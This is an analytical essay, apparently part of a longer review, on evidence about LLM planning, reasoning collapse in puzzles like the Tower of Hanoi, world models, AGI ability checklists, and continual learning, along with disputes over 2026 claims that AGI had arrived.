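The classical planners keep some advantages. They solved all 45 of the lift problems, against 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with ordinary names, and about twice as many of the planetary rover problems. They also run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need many expensive chips. These advantages don't support the claim that language models can't plan. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still describes standard models as failing reliably beyond a few blocks, but it cites studies from 2023 and 2024. Its description fits GPT-4.1, which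 solved 3 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 34.

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, went further in disguising Blocksworld. They turned it into an abstract problem about rewriting a graph, with nothing to suggest towers or gravity. They also asked how short the plans were. If a wanted block has *d* blocks above it, clearing it takes 2*d* actions, because each obstacle has to come off and go down on the table. Stacking the wanted blocks then takes two actions for each one except the lowest, which stays on the table. For target blocks in separate towers, the shortest plan therefore has

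2 × (total number of blocks above the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1) actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 target blocks. It also found shortest plans in the graph version, but began to fail at about 90 targets and failed consistently beyond 150. Removing familiar cues therefore reduced the size of the problems it could solve, but it could still find shortest plans for smaller ones.

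The paper's summary describes the model as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision, but some of the reported results are weaker. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series and only 21% optimally. When two target blocks shared a tower, so the model couldn't clear and stack them independently, the success rate stayed about the same but only 10% of the plans were optimal. Valid plans were 25–35% longer than the shortest possible. Gemini seems to have had an efficient method for one kind of problem and a less efficient one to fall back on.

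### The Tower of Hanoi and a disputed collapse

Another type of experiment makes the problem bigger while keeping the rules and wording the same. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. Newspapers covered it widely, and many readers took it as proof that the models don't reason.

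Its most discussed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes stands on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. An experimenter can make the solution as long as they like by adding disks, while the method stays the same.

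Shojaee and colleagues also used Blocksworld, River Crossing and a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with room for about 64,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). They compared models that reason at length with versions that answer directly.

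On small puzzles, the versions that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves for five disks but failed a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that this was because the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing.

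Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. His best point was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, and the Apple team had marked models as failing when they didn't find a way. Apple's revised paper drops these cases and says that models mostly fail from three pairs onwards anyway.

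Lawsen's other main point was that the models ran out of tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk one about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. The limit doesn't explain failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. One had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and stopping early would not cause a wrong move.

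In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still ran into trouble on Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but found four or five pairs much harder when the boat held three. A boat for four allows a simple routine that the model can repeat, while the smaller boat leaves very few safe sequences. Output limits and impossible puzzles therefore account for some of the zero scores Apple reported, but other failures were real and didn't depend only on the length of the solution.

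Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials, and the models could have remembered the program because it is a textbook exercise. Apple replied that a maths teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair reason to forbid programs in a test of step-by-step reasoning, but such a test is a poor guide to whether a system could do a job, since hardly anyone at work would write out 32,767 moves by hand.

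### Why steady errors look like a collapse

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and an abrupt fall beyond a threshold that varied by task. They had proposed in advance that accuracy should decline gradually if a model really reasons and collapse suddenly if it relies on rules of thumb.

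The Tower of Hanoi is a flawed test because longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently, it completes a solution of *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ. *L* roughly doubles with each added disk, so the model's success rate can fall steeply even if its error rate per move stays small and constant.

Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors did not fit the data well and worked out an alternative. On their account, a model directs its attention slightly wrongly at each step, the errors are related to one another, and a wrong answer appears when they add up to more than some threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, reflects the amount of noise. The other, *q*, is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

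accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table takes the number of moves as *c* and shows what the two accounts predict, using an error rate of 0.1% per move for one and *r* = 1/40,000 for the other. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 92% |
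| 8 | 255 | 77% | 46% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 4% |

The model is the same at seven disks as at nine, although the last column looks like a collapse at eight. Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. It usually fitted well, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure. One of the two researchers works at Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models tested. Their account covers only repetitive tasks with a fixed procedure, so it would not explain why Claude went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing, where the difficulty is finding a safe sequence.

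If small slips are the problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system asked for one move at a time and chose each by a vote among repeated answers. If an answer is wrong one time in a thousand, and errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about once in 100 million moves. But software kept track of the disks between moves, and Apple's experiment was partly meant to test whether models could do that themselves. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a move from carrying it out. It gives models the strategy and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good one that the model carried out wrongly.

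### Whether text can teach everyday physics

Kambhampati's diagnosis, that models fail because they lack a world model, is close to Yann LeCun's case against LLMs. LeCun gave an example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it.

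Chatbots were answering the question correctly within about a year. This is weak evidence that they understand physics, since the question was public by then, but it refutes the claim that they would never get it right. As with the facts in Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, a model can learn this one without anyone spelling it out. People often write about waiters carrying drinks on trays and luggage sliding about in cars, and a model can learn the pattern from those sentences.

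LeCun's broader claim is that text is a poor source for a detailed and reliable model of the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, that is developing an alternative. The design, which he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns mainly from video:

1. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it.
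2. Another network does the same for a part that the first has not seen.
3. A third network predicts the second summary from the first.
4. Training reduces the error in that prediction, with safeguards so that the networks can't succeed by giving every video the same summary.

Because the system predicts a summary instead of the picture itself, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A robot can use it to plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. This shows that the method can produce a useful world model, but not that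 other methods can't.

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) looked for world models in LLMs by asking them to work out the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, a task that psychologists use on people. A system that halves the force needed to lift a weight has a mechanical advantage of 2. Finding it requires understanding how the parts connect. The models received each diagram as code in a drawing language, which made it less likely that the problem had appeared in their training data.

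In the first experiment, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems shown in 810 diagrams, with true values from 1 to 5. They were exactly right 23–26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But their estimates tended to rise with the true value, and the models mostly ignored irrelevant features such as the thickness of the rope. They seem to have relied largely on counting pulleys, a sensible shortcut because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage.

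The next two experiments removed the shortcut by pairing a working system with one that had the same number of pulleys but could not lift anything. When the parts of the broken system were scattered at random, the models picked the working one 81% of the time. When the broken system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight, the two models still available averaged 51%, no better than chance.

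The perturbation is well designed because it removes every cue except the relevant one. The result suggests that the models knew roughly what a pulley system looks like but could not work out how force passes through it. But Robertson and Wolff did not test people on the same code, and most people would struggle to picture a pulley system from a page of coordinates. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and others of that period, none of which reasons at length before answering, so the result doesn't show what the reasoning models of 2026 would do.

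Other researchers look inside the network. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and it could identify which squares held which colour. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's next moves changed to suit that board. So the model was using its representation of the board, and training on sequences alone can produce a world model of a kind.

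A network's world model may be badly flawed. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from New York taxi journeys. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. With an accurate map, it could have found detours around closed streets, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell from almost 100% to 67%.

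Researchers can also trace how a large model reaches an answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin, so it took two steps rather than simply looking up a stored association. Keller and Eisenmann add that such methods still explain only some prompts and a small part of what models do.

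The strongest recent evidence against LeCun's claim that LLMs have no world models is behavioural. A model has to track what each action changes to write a valid plan of several hundred steps in a domain described only by random strings. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and recorded them in a code of its own. Both examples involve small worlds with exact rules. LeCun mostly has in mind spilled liquids, soft objects and crowded rooms, and success at Blocksworld is weak evidence of how well LLMs model those.

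### From one failure to a missing ability

Keller and Eisenmann argue that critics often infer too much from experiments like these. When a model fails a task that people can do, critics conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. Keller and Eisenmann object that this treats abilities as all-or-nothing, when cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary even among people. They give Apple's puzzles as an example of the mistake. That is slightly unfair to Shojaee and colleagues, who claimed that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity, not that the models never reason, although the paper's title suggests the stronger claim.

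Their other example is Tomer Ullman's 2023 study of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still said that she expected chocolate. He concluded that the model probably did not have theory of mind.

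Pi and colleagues re-examined these errors in 2025. Many of the errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The models could apparently represent a belief but had failed to work out what the person could see. Ullman had therefore attributed a real failure to the wrong ability. Tests of one ability nearly always draw on others, so a single failure can't show which ability is missing.

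Keller and Eisenmann infer that a model can give a wrong answer even when it contains the information needed to identify the error. They cite a probe that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy by reading the middle layers of a small Llama model. Their inference needs some caution because a probe can pick up information that a model never uses.

Critics reply that failures on the changed items cast doubt on the earlier successes. If a system gets a sum wrong because the problem mentions that some kiwis are small, they argue, it was not simply adding when it got the original right. They also object to calling the ability partial, because they think the system is using a shortcut, even if that shortcut works in 90% of cases.

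The critics are right that a good perturbation shows what a model's success depends on. If GPT-4.1 goes from solving 20 tasks to solving none when the blocks are renamed, its earlier successes depended on the names, and it is misleading to say that it had a general ability to plan but lacked practice. This result for GPT-4.1 would suggest that the ability is far off only if renaming continued to hurt later models' performance as much, and it stopped doing so within about three years of the first results.

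Critics still have a good case on problems that are hard because of their structure rather than their wording or length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across the river by following a routine but struggled with five pairs in a smaller boat, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped using its efficient method when two target blocks shared a tower. Both models could repeat a method that worked but did worse when the problem required a different one. Researchers could test this more precisely by writing many small puzzles that the usual routine can't solve.

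## Learning after training, and checklists of the abilities AGI needs

The experiments on planning and reasoning test what a model can do in one session. The model itself keeps nothing when the session ends, because its developers fixed its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release. Many sceptics now say that AGI first needs *continual learning*, a model's ability to learn from new experience after training and retain what it learns, without losing earlier skills. Since 2025 they have probably named it more often than any other ability. A closely related ability, storing new memories, also has the lowest score on the best-known checklist of what AGI needs.

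### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search for one decisive ability with a list of ten. Each entry is in effect a small milestone claim, and a system's results on all ten make up a profile. The paper defines an AGI as having at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which corresponds to a score of 100%. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

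They took the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests draw. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points:

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
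| Reading and writing | finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | putting a few nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
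| Visual processing | telling which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing a talk, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In the storage tests, a system must do things like recall a grocery list from earlier in the day, or make a spreadsheet in the format the user explained that week. Both models scored zero on every part. Graders assess the systems by hand, so another team might award different points. The zero is also somewhat harsh. By 2025 ChatGPT could save facts about a user and look them up later, but Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call this a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to cover for a missing ability.

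*Continual Learning* argues that if AGI needs an ability that is still stuck at zero, forecasters have no trend to extend and can't confidently date AGI. That is a fair warning to optimists, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that AGI is far off. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, stayed near zero for only a few months before rising sharply.

Using a human test also assumes that abilities are correlated in machines as they are in people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ tests often predict how well people do at school and work, but that AI systems combine abilities differently. An adult with top marks in mathematics can nearly always remember yesterday, so an examiner doesn't need to test for that. With GPT-5, the examiner has to test each ability separately. A list based on human tests may also leave out abilities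 that vary little among healthy people.

### What an average hides

GPT-5's total is 57%, but its abilities are very uneven. A system a little over half as good as an adult at everything could get the same total. The table below converts each ability to a percentage and combines the ten in different ways. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. The last three profiles are invented.

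| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, memory storage at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last two systems have the same average, but one of them would forget every customer, colleague and instruction overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

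Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an average lets strength in one ability pay for the absence of another. He rescored the two models with a family of averages,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

where the *s* values are the ten scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. Lower values punish weak abilities more, passing through the geometric mean at 0 and approaching the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

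These figures are less exact than they look. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaced each zero score with one part in a million. With ten abilities, a replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve the result. He also cites the closeness of 24% to GPT-5's scores of 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2 as support for his measure, but the two scales have nothing in common, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year. On Fourati's scale, a system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get only about 38%.

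*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by its worst result and requires every family to pass a threshold. This makes every entry on the list necessary for AGI, which is too strict if the list is even slightly wrong. For example, a deaf adult would score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

Choosing how to add up the scores therefore means deciding which abilities AGI can do without, and the psychological theory doesn't settle that. Aguilera Briones similarly objects that the scorer still chooses the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. Changing only the weight on memory storage moves GPT-5's score from 63%, when storage is left out, to 32%, when it counts for half.

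### Levels, percentiles and the lack of new scores

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier Google DeepMind framework, which rates a system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks instead of adding up points. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, "competent" means at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, and "expert" means at least as good as the top tenth of such adults, with two higher levels above that. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging in 2023, and its September 2025 revision still described competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

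Like an average, a standard of "most tasks" allows a system to fail badly at some tasks. Morris and colleagues partly make up for this by naming the ability to learn new tasks as a key prerequisite for generality, which makes learning a necessary milestone by definition. They don't require physical skills, though they accept that these would make a system more general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it.

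DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a checklist. It lists ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). It separates learning from memory, which matters because a system can store records without getting better at anything. Testers would give the same secret tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then report what share of those adults the AI beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues publish no overall average.

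Burnell and colleagues also drop the idea of a contortion. They think testers should assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are often impossible to separate. A product that files its notes and retrieves them reliably could then earn a good memory score, though Hendrycks and colleagues would consider this a workaround. Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach has an awkward consequence: a better harness makes the same model count as more intelligent, as if a calculator made a person cleverer.

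Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and it lists learning among the faculties with the fewest good tests. New scores on the older checklist are also scarce. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used those two models' scores in November. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 with an agent's harness to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. The score of zero therefore describes a model from 2025, and the claim that current systems would still score zero needs separate evidence.

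### The worker who improves on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his own production work, and found it hard to get anything like human labour out of them. The models often did a task fairly well the first time, but they did not improve after that. A human assistant who starts out mediocre gets better over months by noticing mistakes and learning the employer's preferences.

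He compared the usual remedy, a more detailed prompt, to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play a piece and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without having practiced. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel concluded that the models' lack of a basic ability, rather than timid managers, was keeping big companies from using LLMs to transform their work.

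After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly higher than before the operation. Reasoning within a session evidently doesn't require lasting storage, but Molaison could not live independently, let alone hold an ordinary job. Continual learning is therefore a much more plausible requirement for AGI under OpenAI's definition, which concerns work, than for reasoning as such. Molaison also got better over several days at tracing a star seen in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. A person can thus improve at a task without being able to recall new facts, and Patel's argument is mainly about improvement.

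Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a longer list. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post, collects the abilities he has described as missing:

- continual learning, which he sometimes calls long-term memory
- world models
- more consistent reasoning
- hierarchical planning, in which each step breaks down into smaller steps
- inventing new scientific hypotheses

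Hassabis named several of these in an interview and said directly afterwards that AGI was "probably three to five years away". The post's author finds the two statements hard to reconcile, since researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. The complaint is fair to the extent that Hassabis gave no reason to expect all five abilities in that time. But the time already spent on a problem is a poor guide to how much longer it will take to solve. Go programs improved slowly for decades until researchers found a new method, and the best models' planning improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. The author also suggests forecasting each ability separately, and expects this to produce later dates for AGI. It would, but if people then multiplied the probabilities as though the five abilities were independent, that mistake would account for part of the delay in the forecast.

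In December 2025 Patel put his own argument as a dilemma, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories were paying for elaborate training in specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is doubtful, because a company that expects its models to learn Excel for themselves in three years can still earn money from Excel skills now, and a firm that hires fast learners usually prefers ones with some training.

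Patel expects the gap to close gradually. He wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared this to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since.

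### Four ways to carry experience forward

Developers have several means of getting something from one day's work into the next:

| Route | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | leaves the whole record in the model's input | exact details, while they fit | everything once the input is full or the session ends |
| Written memory | the model writes notes or summaries and rereads them | facts, preferences, step-by-step methods | anything nobody wrote down |
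| Retrieval | software searches old records and inserts likely passages | exact wording, from a very large store | whatever the search misses, and links between records |
| Weight updates | further training on the new experience | skill that is hard to put into words | possibly older skills, and a readable record of the lesson |

Long context is the simplest approach. Todd estimated that it could cover about a week of experience in 2026. The limit is partly size. Someone who reads and writes 20,000 words each working day gets through nearly five million in a year, while a window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long inputs are expensive and can overload a model's attention, so that it misses information still in the window.

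Written memory stays within the size limit by discarding most of the record. Patel expected this to work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text, than elsewhere. Even there, he found that a coding assistant would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement after the software had summarized their conversation. The summary presumably included the code's purpose but not the reason for writing it that way.

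Retrieval keeps the original wording but depends on searching for the right thing. If a client phoned in March to reject a proposal because of its tone, a search for "proposal" in June may find the document but miss the call. Hendrycks and colleagues object that retrieval compensates for a model's unreliable recall of its training, which conceals that weakness, and that it also conceals the model's lack of any growing store of personal experience.

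Only weight updates change the model itself. Their classic difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores its skills in the same weights, so adjusting them to reduce errors on a new task can spoil an old one. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, or leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. Hendrycks and colleagues mention LoRA, a method of the latter kind. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights W, LoRA uses

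W + B × A

and trains only B and A, which are long, thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows deep, the two hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. A firm could keep one such addition for its own work and remove it if it did harm. The method doesn't decide which experiences deserve learning, though, and an addition trained on a bad week's work will make the model worse.

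People also rely on diaries, files and colleagues, so using an outside store can't by itself disqualify a machine. If a system has such a store and still fails to improve, that would count against the approach.

### How much experience a lesson takes

Some critics think learning after training would not be enough because it would be too slow. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency and continual learning as separate problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

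A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently children learn from language, since they also see, touch and act, and evolution prepared their brains. Llama 3 has also learned far more than any child about law, chemistry and Portuguese. But few people believe these differences explain the whole gap.

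Slow learning would matter most for knowledge specific to one workplace. Suppose a person needs a week to learn how one office handles complaints, and a machine needs 2,500 times as much experience. Working alone, the machine would need 48 years. If 2,500 copies did the same job in different offices and pooled what they learned, they could learn the parts that are the same everywhere in a week. But pooling would not teach them things specific to one office, such as that its finance director wants a phone call first.

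However, models that learn slowly in training can still learn quickly within a session. With its developer's harness, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than successful human players to master an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. An LLM can also act on a sentence about the finance director as soon as it reads it. The data-efficiency argument is therefore strong against current weight updates but much weaker against learning through context and notes, where the difficulty is retaining what the model learned.

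### Tests over a sequence of jobs

An ordinary benchmark can't measure continual learning, because it resets the system before each question. A test of learning has to present related tasks one after another and compare the experienced system with a fresh copy. If both do equally well on the fifth task, the earlier experience didn't help with it, even if both scores are high. The tester should also repeat an early task at the end to check whether the system has forgotten how to do it.

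*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the sequence of tasks that such a comparison needs. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 ladders of five assignments each, covering 89 professional roles. The assignments in a ladder differ, but knowledge from the lower ones carries over to the higher ones. The agents work with nearly 24,000 real files and 19 imitation office applications that save the agents' changes, and a separate AI agent grades the results against 16,125 human-written criteria. The exam tests 17 combinations of 11 model versions and four harnesses, which helps to separate a model's contribution from that of its memory software. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also tests leading systems in environments that keep their state, and *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests learning from experience in unfamiliar environments.

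Studies suggest that giving agents more written or retrieved memory doesn't always help. LifelongAgentBench, a 2025 test, found that giving agents their earlier attempts had limited value because irrelevant material crowded the context. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), on agents that learn from written lessons, cites several other studies of problems with memory. Xiong and colleagues found that when an agent retrieves a past case similar to the present one, it tends to copy what it did then, so a mistake in the record leads to more mistakes. The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper states their result: *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*. Dong and colleagues studied failures caused by agents' stored skills.

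These results fit Patel's complaint better than the claim that models have no memory. The agents do remember, but they are poor at judging which experiences to keep, when an experience applies, and whether it was a success. People have the same trouble to a lesser degree. It is also a problem that developers can reduce gradually, unlike a complete lack of memory.

### Retraining as a substitute

The main reply to Patel is that machines need not learn as people do. The personal blog post *do we need models to be continuous learners?* sets his essay against the view of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose comparison is with a Boeing 747, which flies without imitating a bird. On this view, developers can combine frequent retraining with good memory:

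1. Thousands of copies of a model work in different places, using notes and retrieval to get through each job.
2. The developer collects records of what succeeded and failed, where customers allow it.
3. It trains the next version on them.
4. Every copy then has the lessons of all the others.

People can't do the last step. Most of a nurse's twenty years of experience is lost when she retires, while a lesson in a model's weights reaches every user on the day of release. The delay can also be short. If a new version comes out every three months, the average wait is six weeks, and the model can use notes until then. ARC Prize posted scores for new OpenAI models in July, September and November 2026, so new versions already come out often, though they don't necessarily learn from customers' work.

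Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to get an AI to do something, "that's it, it's done". A person has to put effort into setting up the task, but only once, and the AI's failure to learn by itself matters little after that.

That works for tasks that stay the same. Many jobs keep changing, and the retraining loop has trouble with changes specific to one firm. The firm may refuse to share its records. Even if it agrees, its habits will appear a few dozen times among billions of examples, and a model that learns slowly from data will barely learn them. Much office work also lacks a clear measure of success. For example, nobody records whether a memo was tactful enough. The loop should therefore work best for skills that many firms share and software can check, such as programming, and worst for what Patel's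 assistant learns in her first six months.

Two readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten disagree about what it would take to give models continual learning. One suspects that it is missing mainly for reasons of cost and convenience, and that companies would pursue it harder if scaling stalled. The other replies that a model which first learned by imitating text can't become a continual learner through later training on problems with checkable answers, and would have to be trained for it from the start. Neither offers an experiment. Lake and Baroni's networks give a small reason to doubt the second reader's pessimism about standard designs, because they learned systematic composition when only their training was changed. But they had that training from the start, as the second reader says a continual learner must.

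Patel and his critics could settle much of their disagreement by placing an AI system and a new employee in the same firm for six months, starting on the same day. The system could keep notes, and its developer could retrain it however it liked. If the system's work improved about as much as the employee's, it would make no practical difference that it learned through notes and retraining. If the system stopped improving after two weeks, better scores on single-session tests would not address Patel's worry.

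### Declaring AGI, and making the coffee

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman ran no such trial before declaring in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Huang had already declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, only days after DeepMind published its ten-faculty framework (Fortune, 2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* recalls that he based the March claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) pointed to the commercial interests behind the September claim. Huang's company sold the chips that trained Astra, and he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which had built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. His claim could still be right, but he should support it with a test that others can check.

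The consultancy Forrester had already published its criteria, in August 2025, when it applied them in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It looked for learning, collaboration and tool-building, and judged that Astra just reached the first of four stages. But a system can reach that stage by working in a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general. Forrester also concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run", so Hendrycks and colleagues would give it no points for memory storage.

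Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then judged Astra by ten harder tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024, before either the definition or Astra, so he did not invent the tasks to avoid calling Astra AGI. But he now has two published standards, and it would help if he said which one defines AGI.

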